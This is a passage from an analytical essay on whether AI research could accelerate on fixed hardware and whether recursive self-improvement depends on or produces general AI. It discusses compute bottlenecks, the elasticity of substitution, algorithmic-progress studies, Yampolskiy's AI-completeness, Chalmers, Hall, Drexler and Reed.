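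All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Each year, researchers could run more and larger experiments and look for easy improvements at sizes nobody had tried. They could do neither on fixed hardware, so Eth and Davidson cut their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 70% as long, so the revised range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

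More copies also help less if AI cannot do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, so plenty of progress on one cannot make up for a shortage on another. In this model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Getting more work out of each chip helps less and less while people remain the bottleneck on the other tasks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop the loop even after AI has taken over every task.

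### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A surge of AI labour could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware if good researchers need fewer experiments. But if every idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps research effort. For example, if σ is 0.5 and there is one unit each of labour and research computing, both equally important, doubling the labour raises research effort by a third. Even unlimited labour can only double it.

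Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its human researchers while its chips stay the same:

- If σ is above 1, progress explodes when the return to research exceeds 1, as in Eth and Davidson's argument.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. With a share of one third, the return would have to exceed 3.
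- If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if β is negative. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought far more computing per employee, and the share of their spending that went to staff fell. If raw computing power is what research needs, these changes imply that the companies readily replaced labour with computing, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

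Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the latest frontier model. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

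The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second model, which in effect assumes that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. The first model's result also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, its σ fell to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

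Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing an experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with one could run experiments at that size. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where the same algorithms also improve the frontier model and testing ideas for the better model still takes as much computing as before.

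Another reply is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI was forecasting how known methods would behave at a larger size, which is easier than finding out whether a new method will work there. Also, in Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to extrapolate from small experiments changes the conditions for an explosion only if it keeps improving. AI researchers might keep improving it by designing better tests, fixing bugs beforehand and stopping unpromising runs early, but nobody has measured how much computing power this could save.

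Training runs also take time, and can currently last three months or more. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still train a model with ten times as much effective computation. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their conclusion holds only if efficiency keeps improving fast enough to shorten every run.

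### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best algorithms show their advantage only in large models. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where that gain came from. They removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations saved less than half the computation, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

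The missing gains seem to come mainly from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending the trend to the training computation typical of notable AI models in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes make up 88% of the gains the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

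This weakens the case for acceleration on fixed hardware, because much of the progress that seemed to come from better ideas may have come from buying more chips. It also changes the calibration, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency for typical notable models grew about 2.1-fold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research drops from 1 to about 0.7, and the threshold rises from 15% to about 23% per ECI point. Even the estimated growth rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later improvement gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

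The factor of 350 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to small errors in the trend. The study also stops in 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length. The experiments do give some support to the idea that researchers can learn from small models, since the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in them. Researchers who know what to look for may be able to spot such trends early, although they could easily discard a method that does worse in small models and better in large ones.

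Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. In the extreme case they use to illustrate the danger, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training computation. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with fixed computing power would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of how many such algorithms exist.

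### The slower loop through money

In practice, companies would keep adding hardware. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the research loop, progress can accelerate even if neither loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

In the calibration, with a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity, the research loop produced 0.56 of a point for each ECI point, so the economic loop would have to supply the other 0.44. If the economic loop works only by financing training runs, and spending on them rises in proportion to revenue, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 7%, since capability responds to computation with the same factor of 6.5.

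AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but nobody knows how much of that growth comes from better models and how much from customers adopting existing ones. Most of the companies' spending depends on outside investors, so investors' expectations could keep the loop going for a while without matching revenue, or could stop it. AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

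The economic loop is also slower. A company can use better software almost immediately, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. AI could shorten some of that time by helping to design chips. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research leads to an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. But building data centres still takes land, power and local consent, and in the United States developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

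## Does recursive self-improvement reduce to general intelligence?

The economic models of acceleration mostly describe an AI system's capability with a single number, so they do not show whether a system good enough at AI research to sustain recursive self-improvement (RSI) could also diagnose an illness or draft a contract. If RSI is AI-complete, such a system could do both. Checking this requires a definition of "AI-complete" exact enough to test a problem against.

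### A definition built on human ability

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) defines an AI problem as one that a human oracle can solve. A human oracle is an imaginary function that takes a string of text or data and returns the answer that people would give. One version, HumanBest, can do anything that any human mind can do, so it proves theorems as well as the best mathematician and diagnoses illnesses as well as the best doctor. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average answer of all human minds.

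A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. The human oracle can solve C.
2. Some algorithm can convert any AI problem into C in polynomial time, which means that the conversion time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length.

Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The test meets condition 1 because people can pass it. It meets condition 2 because the judge can ask any AI problem as a question, such as which treatment to choose for a patient. A machine that always answers as a person would must give the treatment a person would choose, so it solves the original problem.

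Other problems can then be shown to be AI-complete by comparing them with the Turing test. If every question a judge might ask can be turned into an instance of a problem, and solving that instance gives the reply, the problem is at least as hard as the Turing test. Chess doesn't meet this condition because a board position holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. Answering spoken questions does, since text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken one.

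Yampolskiy also defines two looser categories. A problem is AI-hard if a solver for it would also let us solve an AI-complete problem, whether or not people can solve the AI-hard problem. A problem is AI-easy if it can be solved with a solver for some AI problem.

### Where the analogy with NP-completeness breaks down

Unlike NP, which is defined mathematically, the set of AI problems depends on which human oracle one chooses. A machine can pass for an average person without proving a hard theorem, because the average person could not prove it either. The Turing test therefore covers everything HumanBest can do only if the judge expects expert answers in every field.

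NP-completeness is also surprising. Exam timetabling looks like a narrow problem, and it takes ingenuity to show that it can encode every other problem in NP. Showing that the Turing test is AI-complete takes no such ingenuity, because the judge may ask anything and the test therefore already contains every AI problem. As a result, the proof is little help in understanding how different abilities depend on each other.

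A third difference, which matters especially for self-improvement, is that solutions to problems in NP are quick to check, but the human oracle's answers may not be, and experts may disagree about which answer is right.

Even so, the definition improves on relying on opinion. Yampolskiy describes a 2003 proposal by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who counted an AI problem as hard if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that it was hard to solve.

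### A reduction in the wrong direction

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI-complete. He reasons that creating RSI software amounts to creating a program that can write other programs, and he cites his earlier work as showing that this is AI-complete.

But the 2012 paper concluded that programming is AI-hard and does not meet condition 1. It defined programming as turning any description in ordinary language into code that meets every requirement, stated or unstated. Programming is AI-hard because a system that could do this could pass the Turing test. For each remark by the judge, someone could ask the system for a program that replies as an average person would. Programming does not meet condition 1 because some programming tasks may be beyond people. Yampolskiy's example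 is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody was known to be able to do.

RSI has the same problem. People have built better AI systems, but nobody has built one that keeps producing better successors by itself, so we don't know whether the human oracle can solve RSI. The most anyone could prove at present is that RSI is AI-hard.

The 2015 argument also does not prove that RSI is AI-hard. If building a successor is a kind of programming, then a system that can write any program can build a successor, so programming is at least as hard as RSI. Proving that RSI is AI-hard requires the converse, that a system able to build better successors could write any program. But a system that has only written training code might be unable to write payroll software for a hospital.

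The phrase "RSI is AI-complete" runs together three claims that need separate arguments:

- **General AI is enough for RSI.** In Yampolskiy's terms, RSI is AI-easy.
- **A system capable of RSI would provide general AI.** In his terms, RSI is AI-hard.
- **RSI cannot start without general AI.** This has no counterpart in his scheme, because a reduction compares what solvers can do and leaves open how they came to be able to do it.

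### General AI would match human designers

The argument that general AI is enough goes back to Good. The philosopher David Chalmers restates it in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) and supplies a step that Good left unstated, the fourth one here:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
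4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. Each successor can do the same in turn, so there will be an intelligence explosion.

General AI, as most people define it, only has to match people. If we replace "far surpasses" with "matches", step 3 gives a machine that designs as well as people do. It could design another machine as good as itself, because people designed it, but step 5 no longer follows.

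An AI that only matches human designers is still enough for RSI if people can improve on the first general AI, because then the AI can too. Chalmers argues that people probably can, provided that the method used to build it is "extendible", meaning easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because although it creates human-level intelligence, parents cannot produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing. Nor is brain simulation, since simulating a brain more accurately only gives a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so the premise that people can improve on the first general AI seems fairly safe, although human-level intelligence could be the most that people can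 create.

Acceleration needs a further premise, because each machine might be only slightly better than the last. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how it could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, which leads to a 2.5% gain. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good expected, but even an endless series would end up only about 21% above the starting point. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion idea, also treats rapidly accelerating growth as a separate step in the argument.

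AI systems that only match human intelligence could also accelerate progress by running faster. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky in which computer speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers. Once human-level AI systems take over the work and run on the chips they design, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, even if the systems never become more intelligent. But this assumes that improvements do not get harder to find.

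### Turning a self-improver into general AI

Suppose somebody has a system capable of RSI and wants a machine that drafts contracts. They could tell the system to become as good at drafting contracts as the best lawyer, let it build successors until one is that good, and give that successor the client's instructions. The same procedure would work for diagnosing illnesses or planning bridges. If it always worked, every AI problem would reduce to RSI, and RSI would be AI-hard.

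The conversion is easy, since it only adds an instruction to the original problem. But the system must accept any goal its user chooses. A system built only to make training cheaper may have no way to represent a request about contracts, just as a chess position has no way to represent one. The procedure also depends on unlimited improvement, a usable test of success, and sufficient resources.

#### Unlimited improvement

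A system could improve itself for many rounds without ever becoming a competent lawyer. Suppose an ability such as programming amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. According to Chalmers, an explosion in that ability brings an explosion in another ability people care about only if large enough increases in the first always produce some increase in the second.

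Chalmers thinks this is reasonable for programming and some kinds of reasoning, but warns that it does not automatically hold for every ability. It is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Drafting a good contract depends partly on knowing how courts and businesses behave, which programming skill cannot supply without the right data.

#### A usable test of success

The system also has to judge whether a contract written by its successor is good, and some flaws emerge only years later, when the parties have a dispute. Yampolskiy points out that a change usually brings gains in some areas and losses in others, so it may be unclear whether a program that gets better at chess but worse at poker has improved. He adds that nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence above its own level.

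Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can still test a particular program on particular tasks, which is how laboratories choose between models.

Experienced lawyers could grade draft contracts. By definition, people can solve every AI problem, so in principle someone could always help with the grading. Self-improvement with this help might well lead to general AI. But the lawyers would have supplied much of the legal judgement, so this would not show that the ability to self-improve provides every other ability on its own.

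#### Enough resources

When complexity theorists reduce one problem to another, they count the work of translating between the two but not the work the solver does. With RSI, the solver does nearly all the work, including every experiment and training run that leads to a successor that can draft contracts.

If resources are unlimited, the reduction also applies to a program that never improves itself. A simple program could list all possible programs and run each one for a little longer in every round. If any program can pass a given test, this search will eventually find one, so by the same standard it would also provide general AI. To be more useful than exhaustive search, a self-improver has to find capable successors with the chips, data and time that a laboratory actually has, and no theorem shows that it would.

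### The first system may be less general than the last

Even if all these conditions hold, so that a self-improver can eventually provide general AI, the system need not have been general when it started. The first version might be good at programming and running experiments but hopeless at law, and its tenth successor might be competent at all three.

Good did not mention generality in an early version of his argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He expected an "explosion" once a machine was "good enough" to work on designing a better one. Chalmers agrees that the process could in principle start with a system whose overall intelligence is far below human level, as long as it can design better systems. He mentions the Gödel machine as a theoretical example and evolution as an indirect one, since less intelligent creatures eventually gave rise to people. He adds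 that humans are the clearest case of a system with this ability, and that less intelligent systems may lack it.

Yampolskiy sketches an argument against the possibility of RSI that blurs the difference between what a system can do now and what it could become able to do. In the argument, a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Because the rewriting was part of the solution, the program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning would imply that a newborn can already do calculus because she may learn it later.

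If a system "can" do whatever it could do after improving itself, then a self-improver that ends up general was general from the start, and the claim that RSI must start with general AI is true by definition. But the first system might still fail a law exam, whereas general AI in the usual sense has to match people before any self-improvement. Yampolskiy guesses that RSI would need roughly human intelligence to begin, but accepts that a less intelligent system might be enough. Reductions cannot settle whether an AI system skilled at little except AI research could start RSI.

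### Is there a universal level of intelligence?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, avoids the term "AI-complete" because people who use it assume that human intelligence is sufficient. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability, which he calls universality, at which a system can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one.

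His case against universality begins with chimpanzees, which learn many skills but will never create a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans may also have a limit, only a higher one, and no human experiences runaway self-improvement. Half a century of attempts to build self-improving programs had also failed. The most promising were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which appeared to work well at first and then stopped making progress.

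There is also a theoretical objection that any learner fast enough to be useful might be too specialised to be universal. To learn from limited experience, a system must favour some explanations over others. A strong bias of this kind makes learning faster but restricts what the system can learn.

On the other side, Hall cites the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which can find any regularity in any string of symbols. Computers can't carry it out fully, but they can approximate it, and there seems to be no fixed barrier to better approximations. Hall also argues that if every search process eventually stops making progress, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He contrasts modern humans with Neanderthals, whose technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years although their brains were larger. He thinks such a large difference suggests that modern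 humans crossed a threshold.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but there seems to be no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. If people can build one human-level AI, they can build many and organise them as scientists do. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it.

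This example answers the objection about bias fairly well. Different scientists start from different assumptions, and one who turns out to be right can eventually persuade the others. Copies of a single AI model might lose some of this advantage because they would tend to share blind spots. The example is weaker evidence of unlimited self-improvement. Science has accumulated knowledge, but today's scientists have much the same brains as Newton, and the community has depended on growing numbers of people and better instruments. Science could also have a limit that is not yet visible.

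If Hall is right, even the claim that general AI is enough for RSI depends on what "general" means. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of universality and notes that research scientists tend to have an IQ of about 140. In his view, unlimited feedback requires a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. An AI that matched HumanAverage at everything would then be general in one sense but still unable to start RSI.

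Hall expected this to make any takeoff slower. One reason he gave was that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming has turned out to be one of the things AI systems do best.

### The Catch-22

Yampolskiy cites a 2008 paper by Hall for the stronger claim that RSI needs "hyperhuman capability" to get going, which is "a kind of 'Catch 22'". If only RSI can produce more-than-human ability, and RSI cannot start without that ability, it never starts.

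Yampolskiy also reports a related suggestion by Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy better hardware or software than to try to improve itself directly, because it could not compete with an organisation such as Intel. This helps to explain why self-improvement might require so much ability, since the AI would have to outperform a whole industry and not just match one engineer.

But there are other routes to superhuman ability. People might build a superhuman system through ordinary research, as they built every earlier system. Many human-level systems working together might also outperform any human team. The Catch-22 is therefore a serious problem for a single AI working alone, but much less so for a laboratory with enough chips to run many copies of its best model.

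### What happened to earlier AI-complete problems

Researchers have used the label "AI-complete" freely. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of computing slang, gave the examples of seeing and of understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. A 1992 encyclopedia of AI argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Yampolskiy's list of probably AI-complete problems includes machine translation, foreign policy and dreaming, but he offers no proof for any of them.

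Translation is AI-complete in the sense that perfect translation would require almost every other ability, though language models already translate well without matching people at everything. For example, a translator might have to put this passage into French: "If 8,051 is a prime number, I will invite my brother. Otherwise, I will invite my sister. My guest will arrive at noon." The French word for "guest" is *invité* for the brother and *invitée* for the sister. The right choice is *invitée*, because 8,051 is 83 times 97 and therefore not prime, so the guest is the sister.

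Any other yes-or-no question could replace the arithmetic, including one about medicine or law. A translator that never made a mistake would have to answer them all, and the answers to a long enough series could spell out any text. So every problem whose answer can be written down reduces to perfect translation.

Ordinary documents rarely contain such passages, and a translator can be extremely useful while getting them wrong. Similarly, schools use software to draw up timetables every year, although timetabling is NP-complete and no known method is fast in every case. The success of language models therefore shows that good practical translation requires much less than perfect translation. It does not refute the claim that perfect translation is AI-complete, because nobody has achieved perfect translation. Programs built only for translation were widely used before these models appeared,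 which suggests that a narrow system can do much of the practical job.

The label is also hard to test because the problems can be defined broadly or narrowly. The 1992 encyclopedia called image understanding AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". Yampolskiy calls question answering AI-complete only if a question may depend on earlier ones, because IBM's Watson could handle stand-alone quiz questions. So a machine can succeed at the everyday version of a task without settling whether the broader version is AI-complete.

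Programming is the closest precedent for RSI. In 2012, Yampolskiy wrote that no program could write programs outside strictly restricted domains. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, but when Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent write two research papers, expert graders found neither good enough. AI has therefore achieved great practical success at an AI-hard problem before comparable success at everything else. AI research could go the same way. To keep producing better successors, an AI system would have to solve enough of the research problems that actually arise, but it might not need to be able to solve the specially constructed ones that a proof of AI-hardness would rely on.

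## Could an AI skilled only at AI research improve itself, and would the result be general?

Suppose an AI system were excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else. It might be able to start RSI, depending on what AI research involves. Whether its successors became general would depend on which other abilities improved along with their research skill.

### A collection of services with no general agent

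Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described how AI could improve itself without any general agent. In his account, AI development consists of many tasks that AI can take over one at a time. One AI service might suggest network designs, another might write training code, and others might clean data or check results for errors. Each better service speeds up the development of the next, so the technology as a whole improves recursively without any single component having to rewrite itself or manage the whole process.

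Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that includes some for developing new ones. If a client wanted a contract and no existing service could draft one, the collection could build a service that did. The collection would be general as a whole, although each service did a bounded job. So in Drexler's model, RSI can start with narrow systems and end in general ability. He also argued that human oversight need not slow RSI down, because people can guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop.

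A service with a bounded task can still use broad knowledge of the world. Drexler's example is translation, which a system does better with wide knowledge. His proposal therefore implies only that the abilities needed for research don't all have to be in one agent. It doesn't imply that an AI system with little general knowledge could do research.

Developers have since taken a different route. The language models that write training code also translate and answer medical questions, because companies train them on text about almost everything. That counts against Drexler's account of how the components would be made, but bounded tasks might still add up to a research process. The harder problem is work that belongs to no single task, such as noticing that two findings conflict or deciding that a line of experiments has failed. It isn't obvious that a service with a narrow job could do this.

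### How many abilities does research need?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that full automation of research would come late because research takes so many different abilities. They examined 14 tasks that a survey of American occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing, coding and mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six, and the other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

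Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. Much of the work required a physical presence or complicated use of software. They concluded that by the time AI could do all of it, it would already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who handle no tissue samples and run their experiments on computers. But like medical scientists, AI researchers coordinate with colleagues, keep track of a lot of context and carry projects through over months. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed their time and money badly even on a six-day project. So part of the argument applies to AI research, though the occupational survey supports that part least.

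Erdil and Barnett also had an economic reason to expect broad abilities first. By their estimate, R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. A company that wanted the largest market would therefore automate ordinary work.

AI companies have instead converged on coding and AI research, as Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The choice makes sense because AI researchers are expensive to employ, few laws require a human to do their job, and the companies already hold detailed records of the work. Research also tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because a laboratory can throw away nine bad ideas and keep the tenth. These reasons make it likely that AI will take over much of AI research before many other jobs, but they do not show that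 it can take over the rest of that research without broader abilities.

### When partial skill is enough

A system that cannot do all of AI research might still sustain improvement if the laboratory can reorganize its work around what the system does well. Suppose a laboratory has two equally promising lines of research, with half its staff on each, and AI makes work on the first 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the second. The laboratory could move everyone to the first, and its progress would at first be about 30 times as fast. The speedup would shrink as the easy discoveries ran out, but it might still be more than tenfold.

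This works only if discoveries in one line can replace discoveries in the other. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which they cannot. Training relies on two algorithms, and AI can improve only the second. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each algorithm uses half the compute at the start. If AI makes the second ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the second algorithm needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress comes in a "growth spurt", then stalls until someone improves the first algorithm.

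A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. If code already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which cost much more to test. If they are right, an AI system skilled only at cheaply checked optimisation would bring a burst of progress that then stopped, unless the system could also learn to do the other kinds of research.

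### Routine research and new paradigms

Much AI research applies known methods. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a large part of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking that the results make sense. He thinks AI is getting good at these skills. But some research changes the basic approach, or paradigm, as the Transformer did in 2017.

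If general AI needs another such change, AI might not be able to invent new paradigms until it works in a new way, and finding that way would itself take a new paradigm. AI systems that do engineering might make today's research five times as fast, yet people might still have to make the decisive discovery. On this view, success at engineering benchmarks provides little evidence about the abilities that matter most.

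The history of belief propagation, a method for updating probabilities across a network of related variables, seems at first to support this view. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982, but a computer from the 1960s could have run it, and social scientists had been collecting data since the 1800s that it might have helped them analyse. More programmers would apparently not have produced it sooner, because nobody had thought of it.

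In 1962, Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method as Pearl's, to correct errors in transmitted messages. He had not noticed how widely it applied. Pearl saw its general use but at first restricted it to networks without loops, where it gives exact answers. Nobody recognised that the two methods were the same until Radford Neal did in 1996. A research assistant able to compare every published method with every open problem could have suggested Gallager's method to Pearl, and doing so would have required wide reading but little originality.

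AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, also combined techniques that earlier game-playing programs had used. Such cases suggest that research falls on a spectrum between routine work and new paradigms, and that automated researchers could make progress by trying neglected ideas from old papers on modern hardware. Most of these ideas would fail, but a few successes might be enough. Each trial would take computing power, though, and the laboratories' human researchers can already think of more experiments than their chips can run.

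The spectrum does not remove the chicken-and-egg problem. AI could become less useful towards the inventive end, and improving it there could require the inventiveness it lacks. Those who reject the problem reply that experts have often said language models could never do something without a new paradigm, and the models have then done it a year or two later. That record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what models cannot do, but it is only indirect evidence that they could invent a paradigm, because none of those successes involved inventing one.

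#### A milestone and a sign

Another proposal treats routine and frontier research as different stages. Routine research includes training new skills into the next model, which people now do largely by hand. This takes a fairly fixed set of skills, so people could train a model to do it. That model could then add skills to its successor, which could add more to the one after that. Frontier research requires skills and theories that nobody has yet developed, so an AI system must be able to acquire deep new skills by itself.

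On this view, automating routine research is a milestone on the way to general AI, and automating frontier research is a sign that general AI has arrived. RSI could start with routine research and progress to frontier research without a human breakthrough. The proposal assumes, however, that acquiring skills one at a time eventually produces the ability to acquire any skill. If it does not, successive systems could keep gaining skills without ever becoming able to automate frontier research.

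#### How long might a new paradigm take?

Even if general AI does need a new paradigm, the wait may be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time has an even chance of lasting as long again. The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

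The same rule also leaves a 25% chance that an advance like the Transformer will take more than 27 years, so it supports great uncertainty more than an early date. Astral Codex Ten expects the real wait to be shorter, partly because AI systems will add to the number of researchers, but the two sides dispute whether those systems can help find new paradigms. The essay makes a stronger case that a new paradigm, once found, would produce results sooner than the Transformer did. The Transformer took about five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and the computing power they have since built would be available for a new approach from the start.

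### A condition for broad acceleration

If an AI system skilled at research sets off self-sustaining acceleration, its other abilities need not accelerate with it. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency A accelerates when the total elasticity, (1 − β) + λpq, exceeds 1. Their extended model splits capability into narrow capability, the skill at finding better algorithms, and broad capability, the skill at other valuable work. Both rise with A, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, as overall capability does in the baseline model.

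Let b be the percentage by which broad capability rises when A rises by 1%. This percentage may itself change as algorithms improve. Let s be the percentage change in b when A rises by 1%. Broad capability then accelerates if

(1 − β) + λpq + s > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call the extra term a superelasticity because it is the elasticity of an elasticity. If s is zero, each gain in efficiency raises broad capability as much as the one before, so any acceleration in research carries over fully to broad capability. If s is negative, each gain raises broad capability less than the last, so research can speed up while progress in other work slows down.

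Take an invented laboratory where the total elasticity is 1.2. At first, algorithmic efficiency grows by 1% a week. So do two of its AI's abilities, one in coding and optimisation and the other in work that is hard to check, such as advising a company on long-term strategy. By the time efficiency has risen 32-fold, its growth rate has doubled to 2% a week. Coding and optimisation still improve in step with it, at 2% a week. The other ability depends on s:

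| Value of s | Left side of the condition | Gain in hard-to-check work from 1% more efficiency | Weekly growth in hard-to-check work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1% | 2% |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 1% |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

In the last case, coding improves twice as fast as it did at the start, and strategic advice improves half as fast as it did at the start. The advice has still become about 6.5 times as good, on whatever scale the laboratory uses. But if s stayed at −0.4, the advice could never become more than about 12 times as good as it was at the start, however efficient the algorithms became.

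Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero. The ECI's response to extra training computation has stayed about the same over many orders of magnitude, and their calibration uses the same response for better algorithms.

But that estimate is for capability as a whole. Benchmark designers need tasks they can score, so the index could stay on trend while progress in hard-to-check work slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mostly in software, games, mathematics and similar fields, where an AI system can test its own answers. A shortage of data could hold back progress in other fields.

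### Skills that need practice outside the laboratory

Reed's essay explains why that data might be missing. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that automated AI research confined to a data centre would soon improve its test scores more than its abilities. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but thinks it could come only after companies had put AI to work throughout the economy.

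Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work they have little to practise on. Programming is an exception because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For negotiation, it holds plenty of advice but few complete records of negotiators at work. A model trained on advice learns to produce advice that looks good. Reed likens this to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games.

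He also asks how well AI would code today if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the training data. He thinks most other work still has no comparable source of ready-made data.

#### Better algorithms and simulated practice

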